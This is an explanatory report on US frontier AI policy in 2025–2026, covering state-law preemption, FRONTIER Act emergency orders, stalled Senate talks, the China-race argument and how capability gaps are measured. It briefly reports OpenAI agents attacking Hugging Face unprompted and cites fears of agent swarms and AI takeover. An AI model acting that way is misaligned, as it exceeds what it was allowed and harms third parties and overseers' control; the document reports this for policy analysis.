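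In November 2025, Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). He told Republicans to put a ban on state AI rules in the annual defense bill or pass one separately, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). They failed to get it into the defense bill, and Trump turned to an executive order.

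The order, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" laws could also lose some federal broadband money. According to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026), the administration argued that a single framework would help the country keep pace with China. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". A president can tell agencies to sue a state or withhold money from it, but cannot repeal its laws.

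The pressure worked in some places. Virginia legislators held back on AI bills because of the threat to broadband funding, even though the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming the onerous laws, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

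In Utah, the White House opposed a bill by Fiefia, a Republican, that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called the bill "unfixable" in February 2026, and it died in the state Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and he plans to reintroduce the bill. Connecticut and Illinois passed AI laws despite the campaign.

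On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would still let states enforce general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists the framework's seven priorities, which include children, copyright, free speech and American dominance in AI. None of the headings mentions catastrophic risk, so the framework offered little to Democrats who wanted duties on frontier developers. House Republican leaders considered a different trade, which would attach preemption of state AI laws to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

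Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was the first of these proposals to exchange preemption for substantial frontier safety rules. For three years, it would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, while states could still regulate how people use AI. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft) Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, adds that general laws and common-law claims would survive. The preemption went well beyond laws on catastrophic risk. Saxena reports that it would have covered a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft's own transparency and audit rules would also have expired after three years, so both sides would have had a reason to negotiate again.

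Members of both parties opposed the freeze. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Mollenkamp that it would turn the floor set by state laws "into a federal ceiling". A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the freeze in court against other state laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

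The sponsors narrowed the clause for the FRONTIER Act but dropped its time limit. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how companies manage that risk, and incident reports. The change helped win over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft, according to an August announcement carried by Capitol Releases. It did not fully satisfy Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

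The wording leaves several problems for courts:

- "New" could mean that existing state duties survive. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) points the other way, since it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is aimed at.
- The part on incident reports covers any "AI model" and anyone who builds one. A state might therefore be unable to require reports from makers of smaller models, even though the federal reporting duty wouldn't apply to them.
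- A state law that simply prohibited the release of very dangerous models isn't obviously a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. It might survive, which would disappoint companies that expect a single rulebook.

On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect people more. The four proposals would have very different effects if, for example, Illinois wanted to require audits every six months instead of every year.

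| Proposal | State rules that would give way | Duration | Could Illinois require audits every six months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws in general | 10 years | No |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws aimed at the development of AI models | 3 years | Probably not until the freeze ended |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No end date | No |
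| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Rules less protective than the federal ones | Not specified | Yes, if the stricter schedule counts as more protective |

Trahan hasn't released the full text, so it isn't clear who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state law might require faster incident reports but no audits. If courts compared the laws one provision at a time, a company could face the strictest provision from each state, which preemption is supposed to prevent.

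The revision removes much of what Obernolte wanted in the bill, and he had not endorsed it by December 1. Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a summary by Lau and colleagues. House Democrats will have enough votes to pass the bill alone in January, but it will still need Republican votes in the Senate. Some Republicans may prefer a federal floor. Hawley fought the moratorium, and in the House, Maloy wants Utah to keep its own safeguards.

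### The Senate talks of September 2026

Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were trying to settle the same questions in the Senate. On Wednesday, September 9, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, posted on X about her concerns with the legislation. On Thursday, Gold reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. By Friday morning the prospects looked worse, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described renewed disputes over how far the bill should go.

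Later that Friday, Reuters reported that negotiators were still debating the government's power to block models. It also reported that part of the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. This provision is broader than it sounds, because catastrophic risks of this kind are a large part of what the state frontier laws are meant to address. Klobuchar said she wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

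On Monday, September 14, AI stocks fell around the world after Amodei and other company leaders called for slower development. Trump said the same day that existing authorities were adequate, according to Reuters. His statement suggested he wouldn't sign the bill that Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was negotiating. Thune was still publicly defending the idea of legislation.

On Wednesday, September 16, the coalition of advocacy groups demanded a federal floor. Many of the groups were natural allies of Klobuchar's, so their demand probably made it harder for her to give Cruz the preemption he wanted. The same day, Paul blocked Kennedy's kill-switch bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, and asked whether doctors would "have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis", according to Anews. A computing threshold like the FRONTIER Act's would address much of that objection, because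 few medical tools come near it.

On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold that the talks had stalled and the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated". The same day, he blocked Warner's bill to create an AI Safety Board. Senators had now blocked a Republican bill that left control with companies and a Democratic bill that gave the government early access.

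None of the three negotiators has published a full account of why the talks failed. The reported disputes are enough to explain the failure, given how little time the senators had. Each party could also hope for better terms after the election, which was five weeks away.

Democrats will control the Senate's committees from January, and by custom Cantwell, who raised objections during the talks, would replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee. Cruz would lose his power to schedule or withhold a markup, but he could still bring Republican votes. In November he said members of both parties were already talking about next year, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. As of early December, those conversations had not produced a public draft.

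### Who should be able to stop a model, and on what proof?

The best argument for giving a government official the power to stop a model is speed. An AI agent that is attacking computer systems can do a lot of damage while lawyers write briefs. The evidence may be secret, and it will often concern something that hasn't happened yet. Many people could die if an order is wrongly delayed, which is far worse than a company losing some weeks of business to a mistaken order. So an official should be able to order a stop on modest evidence, but need more evidence to keep the order in place.

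The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure broadly follows this reasoning, since a provisional order needs less support than a final one. Under the text filed in the House, the Commerce Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports a provisional order if the company asks for a hearing. A final order also needs a technical assessment if the secretary has published methods for making one. An order can restrict particular users or uses, or allow the model to run only with certain safeguards, rather than shut it down entirely. The secretary has to lift the order once the danger has passed.

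The best argument for making the government persuade a judge first is that the secretary works for the president. The secretary's own department would hold the hearing, and the secretary could overrule the under secretary for AI security, the official most likely to understand the evidence. An administration could use the power to punish a company it disliked or to help a competitor. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models made that fear more plausible. Losing 45 days would also seriously hurt a developer whose lead over its rivals lasts only a few months.

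Anthropic's draft would guard against such abuse by making the government show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent. This need not be slow, since judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. But it could fail if the judge asked for more certainty than anyone can have about a new model. An expert might put the chance of a mass-casualty attack at 2%, which is alarming but hard to call proof that an attack is imminent.

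The FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" standard could be too easy to meet. Federal contracting rules use the phrase for information that supports a reasonable belief, which is a fairly low bar, and the act would apply it to a risk that is already loosely defined. Congress could make the test more precise by stating how likely and how severe the harm must be.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could wait up to 45 days for an independent hearing, and the need for speed alone doesn't justify that delay. When a company challenges an emergency order in court, the judge must set a schedule within 10 days. Congress could allow a court challenge as soon as the secretary issues a provisional order, and leave the order in force while the court considers the challenge, so that the government could still act immediately.

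Kennedy would leave the power to stop a model with the company, which knows its systems best and can act within minutes. This also avoids giving the government a power it might abuse. The approach works if the company notices the problem and wants to stop the model, but OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. A company may also hesitate to switch off its most profitable product over a danger that might never materialize.

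In exchange for accepting the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, companies would gain the right to sue if an administration used another law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to get around this protection by giving a different reason, such as preventing the spread of sensitive technology. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk had been a substantial part of the real reason.

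### The accord and the president's signature

Trump has preferred agreements with companies over legislation. The September accord he signed with the heads of six technology companies relies largely on voluntary steps, and he has encouraged "self-policing", according to the Associated Press.

An accord has advantages over a bill that may never pass. Companies can begin at once and change their methods without waiting for Congress. The accord also covers the leaders of most of the American companies that build the strongest models. But a company can stop complying when the commitments become expensive, which is when they are likely to matter most. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee. If so, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether companies are keeping their promises.

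Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued more broadly against self-policing in December, after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a relationship that may have helped China obtain restricted chips. She said his conduct showed why Congress must pass laws. The episode is a good reason to distrust Nvidia's promises about chip sales, but only indirect evidence of how AI developers would treat a safety audit.

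Trump objects to regulation that could hold the industry back, and he has long wanted a federal law that overrides the states. He might therefore sign a bill that combined strong preemption with light duties. Trahan's November outline would instead leave the strictest state laws standing and add disclosures and audits about AI systems that help build their successors. These changes should please many Democrats, but they remove strong preemption, the part of the bargain Trump has asked for most often.

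If the president vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, including at least 11 Republican senators. A bill can also become law if the president leaves it unsigned for 10 days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. If Congress adjourns before then and prevents him from returning the bill, the unsigned bill dies. The president could therefore block a bill passed in the last days of the lame-duck session by not signing it, and Congress would have no chance to override him.

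Democrats may send Trump a bill that he is likely to veto. Hickenlooper has described the next two years as an "audition" before the 2028 presidential election, and a veto would give the party a clear difference to campaign on. The veto would also leave frontier developers under state laws and voluntary commitments until at least 2029, unless Trump accepted a different bill.

His recent statements leave some room for one. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. He has not said which duties he would accept, but he has said that guardrails must not leave the United States far behind China.

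## The argument that regulation would let China catch up

The usual case against a federal law is that it would slow American AI companies while Chinese ones kept going. The argument has four premises:

1. The rule would delay American developers.
2. Chinese developers would not face a similar delay.
3. The delay would be large compared with the American lead.
4. Losing the lead would be worse than the danger the rule averts.

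A bill's supporters need to refute only one of the argument's premises, and which one is weakest depends on the bill. For a duty to report incidents, the weakest is the premise that the bill would slow development, since reporting hardly delays anyone. A pause of several years plainly would slow development, so the dispute over a pause is about how China would respond and what the United States would lose.

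### Who makes the argument, and against which rules

On September 13, the day after Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump said he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that two weeks later he said people who wanted brakes were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". These remarks are in tension, because a larger lead makes it easier for American companies to accept a short delay.

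House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation", Solender reports. But *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) also quotes Johnson as saying that "we may need to do something". David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture against Amodei's November plan would apply even if China had no AI industry.

Other politicians accept that the US is racing China but dispute that a well-designed safety rule would greatly reduce its lead. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said of rules for frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", according to Kight and colleagues. He also said the country was in a race with China and urged a "light touch". Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, took a similar view in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026).

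Opponents use the argument against three quite different things:

- **Differing state laws.** The cost here is mostly lawyers and paperwork, and this version supports a federal law that preempts the state ones.
- **Testing before release.** A finished model would wait while the government or an outside body examined it.
- **A pause or deliberate slowdown.** Companies would stop or limit the work of making models more capable.

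*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that OpenAI has extended the argument to oppose restrictions on training with copyrighted material. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes companies making the China argument in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Almost any rule burdens a company to some degree, so those making the argument need to estimate how large the burden would be.

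### What a rule would hold up

Most of the bills put their heaviest duties on releasing a model or on paperwork done during development. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make a company get permission before training a model, although an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop training. Under the Senate Democrats' bill, the AI Safety Board would have access to a model for 45 days before release, and the company could work on the model's successor during that time.

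Delaying a model's release still deprives the company of revenue, which helps pay for the chips that train later models. The company also learns less about how customers use the model. But its researchers can use the model internally during the delay, so the country may keep its technical lead even if the company loses sales.

The state laws are too new to be good evidence about these costs. California's law has applied since January 2026, and Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November, according to the dates in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A developer can therefore release models often under disclosure rules, although these models might have come out sooner without the rules.

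Anthropic's own choices are a better clue. Tech Trenches reports that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei wrote in October that it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. He may have meant a lead over other American companies, which were free to keep releasing models. A law binding all American companies would not have let those rivals catch up this way, but Chinese companies still could have. Anthropic also warned in its filing to go public that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies have a legal reason to be accurate in such filings, but they also tend to list every risk they can think of.

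Academic models of AI races usually assume the size of the burden that safety rules place on developers, so they can't be used to measure it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, developers who follow safety procedures pay a fixed cost and advance at a speed of 1, while those who ignore the procedures pay nothing and advance faster. These assumptions are useful for studying when developers will choose to ignore safety procedures, but Congress can't learn from them whether an annual audit takes a week of researchers' time or a month.

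### What China requires of its own developers

China requires many AI companies to complete a regulatory process before they can offer a service to the public. But Trump wrote in September that Xi Jinping had announced China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI", according to Solender.

The process covers generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. A company that has developed or fine-tuned its own model must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. An application that uses a model already on file needs only a simpler registration. By the end of June 2026, 988 services had completed filing and 598 applications had registered, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. Six months earlier, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's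 generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. Even two months is longer than the 45 days in the Senate Democrats' bill.

Once a service is available, it also has to display its model's name and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert. Regulators can take down a service that hasn't filed. AI companions that imitate people need a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as a million registered users, and app stores have to check compliance, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Bird & Bird's *China TMT* describes enforcement against AI-generated content that lacks visible labels or hidden identifiers.

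These rules mainly protect the government's control over public discussion. According to ChinaTalk, the filing system doesn't cover companies' internal use of AI, research that isn't public (including military work) or overseas operations. A Chinese developer can therefore train its next model, and use the current one in its own research, while an application is pending. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* reports that an amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in effect since January 1, 2026, commits the government to strengthening AI risk monitoring and safety oversight. The commitment is general, and detailed duties on catastrophic risk would need further rules.

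Xi has called for such rules. In July 2026 he told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) adds that he wanted laws, technical monitoring, early-warning systems and emergency-response mechanisms. Xi also criticized countries for overusing national security arguments, while Washington was restricting chip exports on those grounds. But calling for rules doesn't by itself slow AI development. Before the two presidents met in September, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

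Chinese developers already wait longer to launch many services at home, so the claim that they face no delay is a weak objection to testing before release. It is a much stronger objection to a pause, because no Chinese rule described here would stop a company from making its models more capable.

China might not use the opportunity fully. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, argued in The Wire China that the country was not racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and the government was focused on getting businesses to use AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a crash program like the Manhattan Project. Their evidence predates the rapid advances of 2026, which may have changed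 minds in Beijing. Chinese companies could also close the gap for ordinary commercial reasons, without a national plan to win a race.

### Amodei's plan to slow down without losing

Amodei's two essays are the most prominent attempt to answer the China objection while asking for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for changing course in September: AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

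Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. In the essay, he proposes three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on standards and speed, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. To stop Beijing from overtaking the United States in the meantime, Amodei supports limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

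In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei instead proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't easily check the delay because only the company knew the original date.

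By Amodei's own figures, the plan depends heavily on restraining China. The September essay suggests that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of one or two years would use up that lead unless China slowed down too or export controls widened the gap.

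Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, draws a more drastic conclusion in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead would last, so the United States needs an international agreement. He wants the country to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

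China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That reaction is understandable, since the plan combines an American slowdown with tighter limits on what China can buy.

### How much of the lead a delay would use up

Analysts disagree about the size of the American lead, so it helps to compare a short one of three months with a longer one of eight. The calculation below makes four assumptions, chosen to be favorable to the China objection:

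- A month has 30 days.
- Without the rule, American developers would produce a new generation of models every six months.
- Each day of waiting before a new generation delays it by a full day.
- Chinese developers keep advancing at their old pace.

| Rule | Delay | If the lead is three months | If the lead is eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 45-day review | 1.5 months, once | 1.5 months left | 6.5 months left |
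| One wait of 60 to 90 days | 2 to 3 months, once | 0 to 1 month left | 5 to 6 months left |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before every generation | 2 to 3 months each time | Gone after one or two generations | Gone after three or four generations |

A wait before each generation would shorten the lead every time, while a one-time delay would shorten it only once. An eight-month lead would last four generations with a two-month wait (8 ÷ 2) and a little under three with a three-month wait (8 ÷ 3). Each generation would take eight or nine months instead of six, so the lead would run out after about 24 to 32 months. A three-month lead would last only 9 to 12 months.

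Delays from reviewing every release don't necessarily add up. If a company trains its next model while the government tests the current one, the tenth model comes out 45 days behind its original schedule, the same as the first. The delays accumulate only if reviews hold up work on the next generation, a distinction that people arguing about delay often overlook.

Amodei's proposal would delay some of that work, but less than the table assumes, because researchers could keep working with older models and run other experiments during the wait. Lifland modeled a 60-to-90-day wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. In the median estimate, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. An eight-month lead would last through both milestones, while a three-month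 lead would shrink to one month at the first and disappear by the second.

Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. If AI were improving itself quickly, each month of lead might be worth far more than it is today. Still, the length of a delay can be a misleading measure of its effect. In the same modeling, Anthropic's six-week delay to training, which Amodei called "very substantial", would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

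### Does a follower slow down when the leader does?

The most doubtful assumption in the table is that Chinese developers would keep advancing at the same pace. A follower can save time by training on the leader's outputs, reading its published research, or simply learning that a method works, so it has less to copy when the leader slows down.

If each American delay held Chinese developers back by half as long, a wait of 60 to 90 days would shorten the US lead by only 30 to 45 days each time, and an eight-month lead would last about five to eight generations instead of three or four. If Chinese developers were delayed just as long as American ones, the lead wouldn't shrink. How long they would actually be delayed is unknown, and it probably differs between companies that mostly copy and those that do more original research.

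The share also depends on the rule. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a review before release delays copying by outsiders. Amodei's waiting period, by contrast, would restrict the use of a new model in further AI research but still let the developer sell access to it. A Chinese company could then train on the model's outputs while the American company that built it had to wait. Congress could reduce this problem by also delaying release, or by finding a way to enforce the restriction against foreign customers.

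A follower can get close to the frontier by copying, but not much beyond it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that China would push the frontier far on its own, so he thinks the American advantage is larger than Amodei thinks it is. This is a good answer to the fear that China would race ahead during a short American delay. It is less reassuring about a pause of several years, which would give Chinese developers time to build up their own research and chip supply.

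### Racing as a danger in itself

Some researchers reply that the race is part of the danger. Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that both a race and talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing leaves less time to work out how to control advanced AI and makes developers more secretive, so the public has less chance to debate the risks.

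*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains the corner-cutting with a simple mathematical model. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

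If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance. Halving the enmity reduces the chance to 40% with the smaller lead and to zero with the larger one. More competitors increase the risk. If capabilities range evenly from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

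Defenders of the China argument can cite the same formula. A longer lead lets the leader be more careful, so a law that used up the lead on useless paperwork would make a disaster more likely. But the lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take precautions. At maximum enmity, the leader in the model uses its entire lead this way.

American companies may not be able to do that on their own, because their closest competitors are usually each other. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks they are rarely more than a few months apart, which is less than the lead over China. A company that voluntarily spends four months on safety may therefore lose its customers to an American rival long before a Chinese one catches up. If a law required every American company to spend the same four months on safety, they could use part of the larger lead over China. This is a strong reason for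 a domestic law even if the country is in a race, but only if the lead is longer than the delay.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the case for racing more directly. They describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race, both end up worse off than if they had held back.

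Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong because racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including a takeover by AI systems with harmful goals and a preventive war by a country that fears losing. The winner would suffer from these too, so being the only country to race may be worth less than mutual restraint. They also question whether building AGI first would let a country dominate the others. They concede that racing might make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and argue that each country's behavior affects the other's.

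The best answer to them is that restraint by one side may achieve nothing. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can keep advancing a technology or permanently stop, and note that the firms could represent countries such as the United States and China. Each advance brings profit but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival also stops.

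If each firm can immediately see the other stop, and each knows the other is rational, they stop at or before a definite point. But if news of a stop arrives late and each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival would never stop, both race until the disaster happens. On this account, an American pause could end a race only if Chinese leaders could verify it and were willing to respond. But if the danger is high, continuing to race is no safer. These results are a reason to build ways to verify restraint before either country relies on it.

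The two models also differ on the effects of information. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams that know each other's capabilities take more risks, because a leader with a close rival has reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's, learning quickly that a rival has stopped generally makes it easier for a firm to stop too, though at middling levels of trust it can tempt the firm to wait for its rival to stop first. Governments might therefore gain more from sharing proof that they are complying with a limit than from publicizing how close the race is.

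In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option brought faster progress and more immediate reward but built up a risk to the player of up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose it partly because of their opponent's behavior and the fear of falling behind, not only because of a taste for risk. Governments have advisers and more time to think, but if leaders react at all similarly, constant warnings about losing to China could make unsafe decisions more likely.

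### How bad would losing the lead be?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's enmity scale offers a way to compare the two dangers. Suppose a law makes a disaster less likely but makes China more likely to take the lead. The law is worth having if the reduction in the chance of disaster is greater than the enmity multiplied by the increase in the chance of losing the lead.

Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 1 in 4 chance that AI would go "really, really badly", the Associated Press reports. Suppose a law reduced that chance from 25% to 20%. Someone who considered losing the lead to China half as bad as such a disaster should accept the law unless it raised the chance of losing the lead by more than 10 percentage points. The limit would be 5 points if they considered the two outcomes equally bad.

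The calculation assumes that China would develop AI safely if it took the lead. The objection to the law would be stronger if Chinese developers were more careless than American ones, because losing the lead would then also raise the chance of disaster. It would be weaker if they were equally careful, or if the United States could catch up again. Many supporters of racing would have an enmity close to 1, because they fear that an authoritarian government would use powerful AI to dominate other countries permanently.

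Most of the harms the FRONTIER Act covers are much smaller than a disaster on that scale, since it defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Preventing one accident of that size would not justify giving up a decisive military advantage. But a company can report an incident within 72 hours without delaying its next model, so the reporting duty would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a few such accidents.

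## How far China trails, and how the gap is measured

The three-month and eight-month leads in the delay calculation are both close to published estimates. CAISI put China eight months behind in May 2026, and an independent researcher's calculation in December gives about three months. Other estimates from 2026 go as low as five weeks, and one analyst claims that China has already caught up. The estimates differ mainly because they are based on different models, tests and dates.

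### Looking back and looking forward

A capability gap is the time a follower takes to reach a level of ability after the frontier has reached it. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two versions. The *backward-looking gap* is how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will take to reach the current frontier. Most published figures are backward-looking because anyone can calculate them from past scores, whereas the forward-looking gap is a forecast.

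The gap can be measured backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, or forward, as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two measures are equal as long as both sides improve at the same steady rate, but they differ when the leader makes a jump. Suppose both sides gain one point a month and the follower is four points behind. If the leader then releases a model six points better than its last one, the backward-looking gap is still four months, but the follower now needs ten months to match the new model.

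Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which scaling01 estimated was about level with the frontier of five months earlier. But if Chinese models continue on their current trend, China would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months.

The forward-looking gap matters more for the argument about a pause. It is the time Chinese companies would need to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models today, assuming the Chinese companies could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from. On scaling01's trend, this gap was a little under eight months when Kimi K3 came out.

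Even the backward-looking gap depends on the method used, because a follower's score rarely equals an earlier frontier score exactly. For Kimi K3, the gap on the same index is 5.3 months counting from the frontier model that scored just below it, 4.4 months counting from the one just above it, and 6.1 months comparing smooth trend lines for the two countries.

### How CAISI turns test results into months

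CAISI borrowed its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. It treats AI models as students and the tasks in benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) as exam questions. Students who solve hard questions are probably able, and questions that only able students solve are probably hard, so a statistician can estimate ability and difficulty together. The method has five steps:

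1. CAISI runs the models on the tasks, with limits on how much text they may process, and marks the answers right or wrong.
2. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.
3. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. In May 2026 CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
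4. CAISI puts the abilities on a scale where every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.
5. It plots the scores against the models' release dates, fits a straight line to each country's frontier models, and compares how far apart in time the two countries reach the same score.

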